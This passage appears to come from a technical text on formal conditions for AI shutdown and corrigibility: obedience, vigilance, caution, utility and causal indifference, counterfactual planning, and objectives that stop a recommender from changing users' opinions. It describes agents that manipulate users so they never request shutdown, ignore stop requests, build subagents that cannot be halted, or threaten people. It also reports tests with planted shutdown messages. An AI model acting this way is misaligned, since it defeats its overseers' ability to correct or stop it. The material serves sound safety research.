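The respectful chatbot is obedient: P(S_{H=0}=0) = 1. The inverting chatbot keeps running every time somebody sets H to 0.

Carey and Everitt also use a weaker condition, obedience "on distribution", which requires P(H=0, S=1) = 0. This means the agent never carries on when the person asks it to shut down. The condition is purely observational, so anyone with complete logs can check it, up to sampling error. But an agent also satisfies it by ensuring that nobody ever asks, whatever it would do if asked.

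An agent can also satisfy one condition and violate the other when its willingness to stop depends on something that prompts requests. Suppose one user in ten is angry, angry users always ask the agent to stop, calm users never do, and the agent stops only for angry users. The logs then show perfect compliance. But if a coin flip decided who asks, the agent would ignore 90% of the requests.

The SWIG for the intervention H=0 shows when logs are enough. For the chatbot it is

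```
M, L → H  |  0 → O_{H=0} → S_{H=0} → U_{H=0} ← L   (the same L)
```

M is constant under either policy, and the only other path from H to S_{H=0}, through L, is blocked at U_{H=0}. H and S_{H=0} are therefore independent, so the probability of stopping under an imposed request equals the probability of stopping among users who ask. Richardson and Robins, in *Single World Intervention Graphs*, call this link between the two distributions modularity. Given modularity, weak obedience implies obedience, as long as some users ask the chatbot to stop. In the example with angry users, mood would have arrows into both H and S_{H=0}, and the link would not hold.

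### Vigilance and caution

An obedient agent does little good if people fail to ask when they should. Write I for everything the person knows when deciding whether to ask, and E_i for an expectation given that I=i. The person is *vigilant* if

E_i[U] < E_i[U_{S=0}] implies H=0.

The left side is the expected utility under the agent's actual policy, and the right side is the expected utility if something imposed a shutdown. A policy *ensures vigilance* if the implication holds with probability 1. People can ask more often than they need to and still be vigilant, so someone who always asks is vigilant.

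Each expectation involves only one world, so nobody has to know both U and U_{S=0} for the same run. Ordinary observation gives the first expectation. An experiment that records I and then shuts the agent down gives the second, since the shutdown comes too late to change what the person knew. Suppose an agent is about to make a trade that gains 2 or loses 1 with equal probability. The expected gain is 0.5, so a vigilant person need not object, although shutting the agent down would have been better in half of all runs.

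A condition that compared the two outcomes run by run would be cross-world. Carey and Everitt use one elsewhere, in their analysis of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a method in which the agent tries to learn a person's preferences and serve them at the same time. To show that such an agent shuts down when it needs to, they assume, among other things, that the person never asks it to shut down in a run where U > U_{D2=0}.

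Vigilance leaves a loophole. An agent can make itself indispensable, so that shutting it down would be a disaster and a vigilant person has no reason to ask. Carey and Everitt therefore call an agent *cautious* if E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. The SWIG for this condition splits S instead of H:

```
M, L → H → O → S  |  0 → U_{S=0} ← L   (the same L)
```

Here the intervention imposes only the shutdown, and the person's request and the agent's response keep their natural values. In the chatbot example, U_{S=0} is always 0, so every policy is cautious.

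An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. The table adds a third policy, "manipulate and obey", with M=1 and O=H.

| Policy | E[U] | Obedient | Ensures vigilance | Instructable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | ½ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulate and invert | ½ | No | Yes | No |
| Manipulate and obey | −½ | Yes | No | No |

The third chatbot would pass any test of whether it shuts down when asked, but it keeps talking to the users it harms because its manipulation stops them from asking.

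The "yes" for vigilance in the middle row is a quirk of the definition. The inverting chatbot stops without being asked for users who would be better off without it. Its actual policy is then never worse for them than a shutdown, so the definition doesn't require them to request one. If the left side were E_i[U_{S=1}], the expected utility of an agent that certainly keeps running, these users would count as not vigilant, but vigilance would still be a single-world claim.

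### Why instructability implies benefit

To prove that a shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, suppose the person could find themselves in a situation i where E_i[U] < E_i[U_{S=0}]. Vigilance means they ask the agent to shut down, and obedience means it does. Consistency means U then equals U_{S=0}, so the two expectations are equal. This contradicts the supposition, so E_i[U] ≥ E_i[U_{S=0}] in every situation that can arise. Averaging over situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and caution makes the right side at least 0.

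The argument uses no other link between worlds, and it requires the chatbot to obey only in runs where the person actually asks it to shut down, so weak obedience would be enough.

Constant supervision is expensive, and Carey and Everitt define an alternative that doesn't need it. A policy is *shutdown aligned* if

E_i[U] < E_i[U_{S=0}] implies P(S=0 given I=i) = 1.

Shutdown alignment requires the agent to shut down when it should, whether or not anybody asks. By the same use of consistency, this amounts to requiring that E_i[U] is never below E_i[U_{S=0}]. Every instructable policy is shutdown aligned, and a shutdown-aligned policy that is also cautious is beneficial. The "manipulate and invert" policy is also shutdown aligned.

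| Property | Formula | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Weak obedience | P(H=0, S=1) = 0 | Observational |
| Obedience | P(S_{H=0}=0) = 1 | Intervention only |
| Vigilance | E_i[U] < E_i[U_{S=0}] implies H=0 | Compares two single-world expectations |
| Caution | E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0 | Intervention only |
| Shutdown alignment | E_i[U] < E_i[U_{S=0}] implies S=0 | Compares two single-world expectations |

Carey and Everitt also prove a partial converse. A cautious, aligned policy is weakly instructable if the agent does not always shut down, its decision determines whether it shuts down, and it remains uncertain about what the person wants. The result does not cover the inverting chatbot, which can work out L exactly from H. As printed, the uncertainty condition requires some chance that a shutdown would be strictly better than the agent's policy. Alignment rules out that chance if anybody ever asks the agent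 to stop, so no aligned agent can meet the condition in that case. The theorem makes more sense with U_{S=1} in place of U.

### When the person changes their mind

If alignment and instructability both guarantee benefit, obedience needs some further justification. Carey and Everitt base it on Alexander Turner's 2020 idea of *non-obstruction*. The test keeps the agent's policy fixed, but replaces the person's utility function with another and lets their behaviour change to match. The policy is non-obstructive for a list of such changes if E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] after each.

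Suppose the user comes to care only about being obeyed, so that U is 1 when S=H and −1 otherwise. The respectful chatbot gets 1. The inverting chatbot disobeys every time and gets −1, while shutting it down would give 0 on average. The inverting chatbot had served the user well only because it was right about what the user wanted.

Carey and Everitt give an example in which a CIRL agent makes this kind of bet. An operator has one of three preferences, and the agent picks one of three matching actions. The agent can manipulate the operator, which shifts the operator's report by one place, and then undo the shift when it reads the report. If it puts more weight on this model of the operator, manipulating and decoding is its best policy, with an expected utility above ⅔. But if the operator reports accurately despite the manipulation, the policy's utility is −⅔, which is worse than shutting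 down. Leaving the operator alone and following the report gives a utility of ⅔ either way.

Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every *vigilance-preserving* change. The proof that obedience and vigilance imply non-obstruction repeats the proof of benefit without its last step. Obedience survives the change because imposing H=0 overrides the person's new habits, and the new utility comes after the shutdown. To prove the converse, Carey and Everitt construct a change under which the policy is obstructive. If the agent disobeys in some situation, the change makes the person ask for shutdown there and attaches an enormous utility penalty to being ignored. If the person fails to ask when they should, the change attaches the penalty to that failure. Weak obedience is no longer enough, since the person may start asking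 in situations where they never asked before.

The theorem does not depend on caution, so an agent can be non-obstructive even if it is indispensable. Even full instructability permits some manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue because the overall effect is good.

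The cross-world claim is in the phrase "vigilance-preserving". Let C be 1 in a run where the person fails to ask although a shutdown was needed, and 0 otherwise, and let C′ be the same variable after the change. The change preserves vigilance if, for every setting ε of the noise,

C(ε) = 0 implies C′(ε) = 0.

In other words, no run may acquire a lapse that it did not have before.

When the policy ensures vigilance, C is 0 in every run that has positive probability, so the condition no longer has a cross-world part and reduces to P(C′=0) = 1. An experimenter who can measure utility could check this in the changed world alone.

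Suppose vigilance is only very likely, with lapses in 1% of runs both before and after the change. The change preserves vigilance if the same distracted people lapse both times, but not if the new preferences make those people attentive and others careless. Lapses are equally frequent in both cases, so their frequency doesn't determine the share of runs with a new lapse, which can be anything from 0% to 1%. Experiments can show whether the change preserves vigilance only if lapses become more common, which means it doesn't, or disappear, which means it does.

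A weaker guarantee survives without any comparison of runs. If the agent is obedient, its policy can do worse than shutdown only through lapses, so after the change

E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] − P(C′=1) × (average expected loss in a lapse).

If lapses occur in 1% of runs and lose 1,000 on average, the policy can do at most 10 worse than shutdown. This bound uses only single-world quantities, with the request at its natural value. But it requires knowing how bad a lapse can be, which the theorem does not need because it requires certainty.

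### Whether the request makes a difference

Obedience describes what the agent does when the person asks it to shut down. For agents that make a single decision D, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies a related question, whether the request affects D. A policy *responds* to a variable X if D_{X=x}(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some intervention X=x and some setting ε of the noise. X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. If the request H has a response incentive, then under every optimal policy there is a run in which some change to the request would have changed the decision.

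We can use the graph to rule out such an incentive. An observation cannot help the agent if it is d-separated from the utility that the decision D affects, given D and the agent's other observations. We delete the arrow from each such observation into D. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on a variable X is possible only if a directed path from X to D remains. Their example is a program that predicts students' grades from their gender and their high school. Race influences which school a student attends, and the school helps to predict the grade, so a response incentive on race is possible. Gender does not help to predict the grade, so a response incentive on gender is impossible.

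In the earlier graph H → S → U, where the agent earns a point for running, the request gives no information about U once S is known. Deleting the arrow from H to S leaves no path from H to U, and some optimal policy ignores the request in every run. In the chatbot example, with M fixed, the request reveals what the user wants, so the arrow stays. The arrow doesn't guarantee obedience, since the inverting chatbot responds to every request by doing the opposite.

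The absence of a response is easy to read from the graph because it does not depend on the noise. If no path leads from the request to the decision, the decision rule receives the same inputs in both worlds and gives the same output in every run. The strength of a response is harder to determine. A natural measure is the share of runs in which the request changes the outcome, P(S_{H=0} ≠ S_{H=1}), a cross-world quantity that is 100% in model A and 80% in model B. Carey notes that the graphical criteria do not measure strength either, since a remaining path shows only that some model with that graph has the incentive.

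If an experiment shows that the agent stops more often with a request than without one, then the request makes it stop in at least some runs. If the frequencies are equal, the request may still affect individual runs, because it could cause the agent to stop in some and prevent it from stopping in equally many others.

### Testing language models

To estimate P(S_{H=0}=0), an experimenter has to issue the shutdown request at times chosen independently of anything else that affects whether the agent stops. Real requests tend to come when something has gone wrong, and an agent may behave differently then.

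In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work. They took 50 tasks or sessions from each of three software-engineering datasets, cut each recording at ten random points, and used six wordings of the request. Seven models responded to every combination, giving 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the operator.

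Across all models, agents failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, two collections of benchmark tasks, and 1.4% on SWE-chat, a set of real developers' sessions with coding agents. The highest rate on any dataset was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. Randomizing the timing of requests was important because compliance varied widely over the recording. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen failed to comply with 21.6% of requests in the first tenth of the recording and 2.9% in the last, so testing at only one of those points would have given a misleading figure.

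These rates estimate P(S_{H=0}=1), which is how far the chatbot falls short of obedience, averaged over the chosen tasks, moments and wordings. They do not estimate weak obedience, which would require records of requests that users made themselves. They also do not measure how much the request changes behaviour, because the design has no matching runs without a request.

The tests measure the decision D2 rather than the shutdown S, because the experimenters blocked all task commands and a reply that accepts termination does not show that a process ended. In the SWE-chat tests, the recorded work may also come from a different model, in which case the result describes how a model makes the second decision after another agent has made the first.

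Four of the models never failed on SWE-chat in about 3,000 tests each. If those tests were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. But the tests all come from the same 50 sessions, so they are weaker evidence than independent tests would be.

Obedience rates also depend on what counts as a request. In a separate run, Biyani and colleagues sent the same six messages without a signature or a named operator, at one random point per task and wording. Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23.0% for Fable 5, but fell slightly for DeepSeek V4 Pro. They also planted shutdown messages in files and query results that the agents read while working, where the right response is to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 such cases and Qwen in none. Coding all these messages as H=0 could make consistency fail,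 so anyone reporting an obedience rate should state which kind of request it covers.

Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent could score perfectly on their test by manipulating its operator into never asking it to shut down. They propose further tests in which the agent can influence whether and when a request arrives. Such tests could show that an agent reduces the number of requests, but not whether the missing requests were needed. Whether they were needed depends on the person's true utility, which appears in the definitions of both vigilance and caution.

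*Human Control* includes an algorithm that maximises any chosen reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution, and its output is instructable whenever some policy meets all three constraints. The algorithm needs the person's utility function, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who knew that function could simply build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan in front of the person, or penalties for large and irreversible effects. Obedience does not require knowing anyone's utility function, but somebody still has to define shutdown. Switching off a system that controls an electricity network may be dangerous, and switching off any system achieves little if it has already passed its work to other agents.

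## An agent made indifferent to its off switch

An agent that earns reward only while it runs has a reason to keep people from asking it to stop. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue against simply penalising interference, because the agent would then search for kinds of interference that the penalty doesn't cover. Several proposals instead change the reward so that the agent gains nothing by influencing the request. Unlike Carey and Everitt's constrained algorithm, these proposals don't need the person's true utility function, but they depend on a counterfactual quantity, the reward the agent would have earned if nobody had asked it to stop.

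### Compensation for shutting down

Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 from carrying on. It has an incentive to prevent a shutdown request if shutting down gives it 8, and to provoke one, perhaps by doing damage on purpose, if shutting down gives it 12. Setting the shutdown utility at exactly 10 removes both incentives only until the agent's prospects change, so Soares and colleagues let that utility depend on what the agent has done so far.

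As in Carey and Everitt's shutdown problem, the agent chooses D1, sees the request H (0 if somebody asks it to stop) and then chooses D2. The programmers supply two rewards, R^N for normal work and R^S for shutting down properly. The agent receives R^N if nobody asks and R^S + f if somebody does, where

f = E[R^N | H=1] − E[R^S | H=0].

Both expectations assume the D1 that the agent chose. The subtraction cancels what the agent expects to earn by shutting down, and the first term replaces it with the expected reward in runs without a request. The expected total is therefore

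P(H=1) E[R^N | H=1] + P(H=0) (E[R^S | H=0] + f) = E[R^N | H=1].

The total no longer depends directly on the probability of a request, so the agent won't sacrifice any of E[R^N | H=1] to change that probability. The agent still shuts down when asked, because by then f is fixed and D2 affects only R^S.

This method, called utility indifference, goes back to a paper of the same name (Armstrong, 2010). Armstrong imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system that turned against people. If the system valued exploding and not exploding equally, it would have no reason to seize the detonator first. Armstrong made the system indifferent to a random event, such as a quantum measurement, rather than to the guard's decision. The measurement would set off the explosives with very high probability. For each possible history up to the measurement, the compensation gives both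 results the same expected utility.

Indifference also depends on when the agent calculates its expected reward. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which the reward for shutting down equals the reward the agent expects once it has reached the button. Such an agent may still gain by taking a route that avoids the button, or by turning itself into an agent without one.

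### A project that fails half the time

An agent works on a project that would succeed in half of all runs if the agent carried on. G is 1 in those runs and 0 in the others. R^N is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent can leave the human alone, so that the human's decision to press the off button is independent of G, or it can arrange for the human to press the button exactly when G=0.

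If the agent leaves the human alone, half of the runs without a press succeed, and E[R^N | H=1] is 0.5. Under the arrangement, the runs without a press are exactly the successful ones, so the expectation rises to 1. A utility-indifferent agent therefore prefers the arrangement, although no more projects succeed under it.

Soares and colleagues discovered this problem in an example where the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent raises its score from 5 to 10 by building a small arm that presses the button on tails. They compare this to "managing the news", David Lewis's criticism of a decision theory that values actions for the good news they bring.

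The same reasoning can make an agent prefer bad gambles. Suppose the agent could swap the project for a gamble that gives a reward of 100 once in a thousand runs and 0 otherwise, for an expected reward of 0.1. If the human presses the button after every loss, every run without a press is a win, so the agent's score is 100. An agent that cannot reach the button might plan to do damage after every loss so that people press it.

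Setting H to 1 by intervention gives a different answer. The project then succeeds whenever G=1, whatever the agent has arranged, so the expected reward stays at 0.5. The SWIG under the arrangement is

```
G → H  |  1 → R^N_{H=1} ← G   (the same G)
```

By consistency, R^N equals R^N_{H=1} in every run where nobody presses the button. Utility indifference therefore averages the potential outcome R^N_{H=1} over only the runs without a press, giving E[R^N_{H=1} | H=1], while the intervention averages it over all runs, giving E[R^N_{H=1}]. The two averages are equal when H is independent of R^N_{H=1}, but the agent's arrangement removes that independence.

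Armstrong's random event avoids the problem. Nothing the agent does can link a quantum measurement to the project's prospects, so conditioning on the result is equivalent to setting it. Armstrong also wanted to avoid a division by zero, which the arrangement can cause if the compensation depends on the history. If the agent can see that a project is failing before the human presses the button, the compensation should be the average reward of failing projects that nobody stops. But the human stops all of them, so there is nothing to average.

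### Setting the request by intervention

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might work where conditioning fails, and left the details to others. Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, analyses an objective of this kind. *Human Control* calls it causal indifference and writes it as

E[R^N_{H=1}] + E[R^S_{H=0}].

The first term is the reward for normal work if a shutdown request is prevented, and the second is the reward for shutting down if a request is imposed. The agent still sees the request before choosing D2, so it can prepare for both cases. In the project example, the arrangement leaves both terms unchanged.

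Taylor describes a device that turns these interventions into real events. A hidden die has two results that each occur with a small probability ε. On one, a mechanism holds the button up even if someone pushes it. On the other, a mechanism presses it. The agent receives the reward for normal work in the first case, the reward for shutting down in the second, and nothing in all other runs. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove that if an agent's reward is constant whenever some event outside its control occurs, the agent behaves as if that event were impossible. So Taylor's agent plans as if one of the mechanisms always intervened.

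Rolling the die is also a randomised experiment, so the average reward in runs where the mechanism holds the button up estimates E[R^N_{H=1}] without any assumptions about why people press the button. But a small ε leaves few such runs to learn from.

### What this run would have earned

Compensation could also mean something more literal: when the human presses the button, the agent receives what this very run would have earned if the human had not pressed it. That amount is R^N_{H=1}. Leaving R^S aside, the agent then gets R^N_{H=1} in every run, either as ordinary reward or as compensation, and its expected total is

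P(H=1) E[R^N_{H=1} | H=1] + P(H=0) E[R^N_{H=1} | H=0] = E[R^N_{H=1}].

Under the arrangement, this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The human stops only projects that would have failed, so the compensation is 0. Under utility indifference, the compensation would have been 1 for each stopped project.

The average compensation, E[R^N_{H=1} | H=0], is a single-world quantity with a natural value. The SWIG above can express it because the graph contains both H and R^N_{H=1}. An experimenter can measure it by intercepting requests and letting the agent continue.

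The exact compensation for one run is harder to determine. Suppose the agent leaves the human alone, and a team of people takes over the project after each shutdown. The team also succeeds half the time. In one SCM, the agent and the team can complete the same half of the projects. In another, the agent can complete only the half that the team cannot. Experiments that set H give the same results in both models. But when the team succeeds, the compensation is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. Calculating the exact compensation therefore requires a full SCM, including a coupling between the agent's and the team's success that these experiments cannot reveal.

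Designers who only want to remove the agent's reason to influence the request don't need this much. An agent that maximises expected reward chooses D1 based on the average compensation, so both models give it the same incentive.

### Planning without a working button

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) changes the model the agent plans with instead of adding compensation to its reward. The agent learns to predict its real environment, which Holtman calls the *learning world*. From these predictions it builds a *planning world*, in which pressing the stop button has no effect on the agent. It finds the best policy for the planning world and follows it in the real one, where a separate rule makes it do nothing once somebody has pressed the button.

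We can write this with a variable M for the agent's operating mode, "go" or "stop". In the planning world, we set M to "go" but people still press the button as they otherwise would, so the agent maximises E[R^N_{M=go}].

| Proposal | What the agent maximises when choosing D1 | Agent leaves the human alone | Human presses only on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | E[R^N given H=1] | 0.5 | 1 |
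| Causal indifference | E[R^N_{H=1}] + E[R^S_{H=0}] | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Compensation run by run | E[R^N_{H=1}] | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual planning | E[R^N_{M=go}] | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The figures assume that R^S is 0 when the agent shuts down properly.

Interventions on H and M can affect people differently. Someone who decides not to press the button may be content, but someone who presses it and finds that it doesn't work is probably alarmed. Armstrong's later catalogue, *All the indifference designs*, identifies this as a fault of the causal approach. Taylor's mechanism resembles Holtman's intervention on M because it blocks the button without changing the decision to press it. If H=1 covers both the contented person and the alarmed one, consistency can fail, as it did when polite messages and console commands were both coded as H=0.

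The difference gives the agent new reasons to interfere. In Taylor's example, people who find that the button doesn't work try to bomb the agent, which can protect its normal reward by manipulating them not to. Holtman's paperclip-making agent might threaten people to get their help. If blocking access to the stop button first would make the threats work better in the planning world, the agent would also block it in the real world. Defining H as the person's decision would avoid having a button that doesn't work in the formal model, but no mechanism can make an alarmed person content.

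### Subagents, bets and uninformed people

Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software for heavy machinery. Suppose that making the machines halt on a shutdown request lowers the expected R^N from 10 to 9.9. If the machines don't halt, R^S after a request is −1,000 instead of 0. A utility-indifferent agent compares only 10 with 9.9, because the compensation f cancels the penalty of 1,000 when a request comes. It therefore writes software that doesn't halt the machines on request. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice however small the gain in expected R^N and however large the penalty.

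Under causal indifference, the agent compares 10 − 1,000 with 9.9 + 0, so it builds machines that halt. Run-by-run compensation has the same flaw as utility indifference if it also cancels the expected R^S. Holtman's agent has no reason to make its subagents stoppable either, since requests have no effect in the planning world. Holtman adds an interlock that shuts the agent down if its projected score exceeds a limit, which might happen before the agent finishes building a powerful subagent. But the interlock doesn't stop a subagent that is already running, and Holtman says the general problem is unsolved.

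None of the four objectives rewards the agent for helping people make the right request. Suppose the agent notices a fault that its user has missed, and warning the user would slightly reduce its reward. Causal indifference holds the request fixed in both of its terms, so the agent gains nothing from a better-informed request and stays silent.

Manipulation can also be a side effect of earning more reward. Carey and Everitt construct an example in which manipulating a person increases the agent's normal reward but can also stop the person from requesting a shutdown they need. Under either utility indifference or causal indifference, the agent chooses to manipulate, which leaves the person with an expected utility of −¼.

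Indifferent agents also make bad bets. A utility-indifferent agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button, so it would accept a bet that wins a cent if nobody does and loses 1,000 if somebody does. Taylor's agent acts as if the state of the button were unrelated to whether people tried to press it, and accepts bets that make sense only on that assumption. Armstrong's *The best value indifference method so far* proposes correcting the agent's probabilities for which reward function it should follow. The agent's actions can then no longer shift the average of these probabilities, and its bets about the world remain accurate. But after several corrections, the agent may pursue a reward function that people didn't intend.

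Even a working indifference method can be fragile. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that their corrective reward is unstable, because an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. Holtman notes that an agent can be indifferent to a signal but not to the hardware that carries it. For example, a paperclip maker might dismantle the terminal that people use to update its reward function for scrap metal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent an easier-to-get supply of metal nearby.

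### When indifference makes an agent instructable

Carey and Everitt prove that both utility indifference and causal indifference can produce an instructable agent, one that obeys, keeps the person vigilant and is safe to shut down. In both proofs, R^S is 0 if the agent shuts down and a large penalty, −k, if it doesn't. The other conditions differ:

| | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
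|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Every policy whose first decision maximises E[R^N given H=1] ensures vigilance | Every policy that maximises the objective ensures vigilance, for all large enough k |
| Ability to obey | Each of those first decisions leaves the agent able to obey any requests that people actually make | At least one obedient policy exists |
| Caution | Shutdown has non-negative expected utility under every policy | Shutdown has non-negative expected utility under every policy that maximises the objective, for all large enough k |
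| Possible requests | Under every policy, people sometimes ask and sometimes don't | No condition |
| Result | Weakly instructable | Fully instructable |

The second row reflects the subagent problem. Utility indifference gives the agent no reason to preserve its ability to shut down, so the theorem has to assume that none of the agent's preferred first decisions removes that ability. Causal indifference requires only that an obedient policy exist, because a large enough penalty makes the agent choose such a policy.

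The results differ because the penalties apply to different runs. Utility indifference penalises the agent for ignoring stop requests that people actually make, so an agent that stops only for angry users escapes the penalty if only angry users ask. Causal indifference also imposes the request in runs with calm users, and penalises the agent if it keeps running.

The vigilance conditions assume much of what a designer would want the methods to achieve. As the manipulation example shows, an objective that ignores the agent's effect on the shutdown request doesn't guarantee that people will request shutdown when they should. Designers can run either algorithm without knowing the person's true utility, but they need to know something about it to check whether the theorem applies.

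## A recommender that must not manipulate its users

Indifference methods remove an agent's reason to influence a single yes-or-no request. A recommender system influences something harder to define, its users' opinions. It chooses which posts to show (D), the posts influence the user's opinions (W), and both posts and opinions affect whether the user clicks (U):

```
D → W → U
D → U
```

A recommender trained to collect clicks over a long period may get more of them by changing its users. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of emotional users, whose clicks may be easier to predict. Almost any feed changes opinions to some extent, as a newspaper does, so requiring that D have no effect on W would be unreasonable. The safety property is narrower and requires only that the recommender not gain clicks through its posts' effect on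 people's opinions.

### The incentive to change opinions

Under an older definition, an agent has an incentive to control a variable if it would gain from being able to set that variable to any value it liked. A chess program would then have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, although it has no way to do so. Carey and colleagues count only the changes that the agent's own decision can bring about.

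Suppose the best policy shows a user feed c, and the recommender could have shown feed d instead. The nested counterfactual U_{W_d} is the user's response to feed c if they held the opinions that feed d would have given them. Everitt and colleagues call the resulting condition an *instrumental control incentive*. It is present on W if, under every optimal policy, some alternative d gives

E[U_{W_d}] ≠ E[U],

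where both expectations are conditional on what the recommender observes when it decides.

The user sees feed c on both sides of this comparison, and only the opinions differ. Writing out the feed makes this explicit:

E[U] − E[U_{W_d}] = E[U_{D=c, W_c}] − E[U_{D=c, W_d}].

In mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that divides an effect among the causal paths that produce it, this difference is the natural indirect effect of showing c instead of d. It measures how many clicks the recommender gains through the change in opinions. The difference can be negative, for example when a feed puts people off the subject but its headlines attract enough clicks to keep it the best choice. The definition counts that as an incentive too, because the recommender's effect on opinions still changes how many clicks it gets.

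### Reading an absence from the graph

An instrumental control incentive on W is possible only if a directed path leads from D through W to U. As with response incentives, a missing path rules out the incentive whatever the noise. Without a path from D to W, W_d = W, and without one from W to U, replacing W by W_d cannot change U. Ruling out the incentive therefore does not require cross-world independence.

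Whenever such a path exists, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues construct one by setting each variable on the path equal to the one before it. The best decision is then D=1, which gives a utility of 1, and resetting the opinions to what they would be under D=0 reduces the utility to 0. Other models with the same graph have no incentive, for example when all the available feeds have the same effect on opinions.

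A designer can therefore remove the incentive by changing the objective to remove the path. Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks a model predicts from the user's original opinions. Carey later describes a similar reward, the clicks the user would give after seeing inert posts that leave opinions unchanged. The recommender still has an incentive to raise these hypothetical clicks, and therefore to find posts that people like.

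The graph guarantees this only if the reward is independent of the changed opinions. A click predictor trained on long browsing sessions may have learned that one inflammatory post leads to clicks on the next, in which case its predictions include the effect of changing the user. Carey and colleagues suggest training the predictor on data in which each person sees only one post. They also warn about proxies. If a user's mood changes along with their opinions and the recommender still has an incentive to influence mood, it may choose the same posts as before.

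### Measuring the incentive

If the path remains, we may want to know how strong the incentive is. Suppose opinions take the values 0 and 1, and each user either clicks or doesn't. With feed c, 80% of users click if an experimenter sets their opinion to 1, and 40% click if it is set to 0. Feed d gives opinion 1 to half of all users. What share of users would click on feed c if they had the opinions that feed d would have given them?

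If W_d is independent of how a user with a given opinion would respond to feed c, the answer is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

This is the same kind of cross-world independence that the nested formula for the progress report needed. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) gives bounds that don't require it. For each opinion w, the share of users who would both hold w under feed d and click on feed c if they held w is at most the smaller of the two separate shares and at least their sum minus 1. The range is therefore 0.3 to 0.5 for opinion 1 and 0 to 0.4 for opinion 0. Adding these, the answer can be anything from 0.3 to 0.9.

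Robins and colleagues call these bounds sharp, while Breum and colleagues describe them as valid but not necessarily sharp. In this example, we can construct a population for each end of the range:

| Opinion under feed d | Share of users | Would click on c with that opinion, high end | Would click on c with that opinion, low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | All | Three in five |
| 0 | 50% | Four in five | None |
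| Total clicking | | 90% | 30% |

At the high end, people click most when they hold the opinions that feed d would have given them, and at the low end they click least when they hold those opinions.

Suppose feed c gives every user opinion 1, so that 80% click. If d is the only alternative, the natural indirect effect is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 under independence, but it can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.5 without it. Since this range includes zero, these experiments cannot establish even that the incentive exists.

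Even a careful experiment might not reveal a dependence between the two worlds. Robins and colleagues show why with a hypothetical pair of studies on ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. In a trial, a coin flip determines who takes the drug, and participants can visit a clinic that treats a harmful side effect. People in a second group, outside the trial, choose whether to buy the drug and have no clinic. Some people are more willing than others to accept medical care. In the trial, this willingness affects who uses the clinic but not who takes the drug. Outside the trial, it affects who takes the drug but has no other effect on eyesight, because there is no clinic to visit. So neither group shows any confounding between the drug and eyesight.

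The nested counterfactual combines the two groups. It is the eyesight people would have if they had the clinic but made the same choice about the drug as they would outside the trial. Readiness affects both parts of this combination, so cross-world independence fails. An analyst who records only the group, the drug and eyesight would find no sign of the problem, even after randomising the group and the drug.

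The same could happen with feeds. Feed d might show a variety of views that change curious people's opinions, while feed c gives everyone the same opinion but links to long articles that mostly curious people click. Curiosity then causes no confounding under either feed, yet W_d still predicts who would click the links in feed c.

### Objectives that leave out a path

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn the nested counterfactual into a training objective. They start with *delicate* state, their term for a part of the environment that is both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political opinions are an example, since ranking them at all may be unethical. A market price can be another, because the law may forbid traders from deliberately influencing it.

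The method scores each possible feed a by the clicks it would earn if the user's opinions developed as they would under some default feed d. Leaving out a constant, the objective is

E[U_{D=a, W_d}].

The utility includes the direct effect of a on clicks, but only the default's effect through opinions. The recommender's choice cannot change W_d, so the modified problem has no path from the decision through opinions to utility, and the recommender has no incentive to influence opinions.

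In the numerical example, feed c scores 0.6 under independence, but its score could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9. The default feed's score is the share of users who click on it, which an experiment can measure. If that share is 0.5, the unknown coupling determines which feed scores higher under the objective.

In practice, the designers have to supply values for the opinions. Farquhar and colleagues propose three ways to do it:

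| Baseline | Opinions used in the score | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Drawn from the distribution that a trusted default policy would produce | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State | Drawn from a chosen rule for how opinions change | Knowledge of how opinions usually develop |
| Fixed state | The user's opinions at the start | A record of them, and little expected change |

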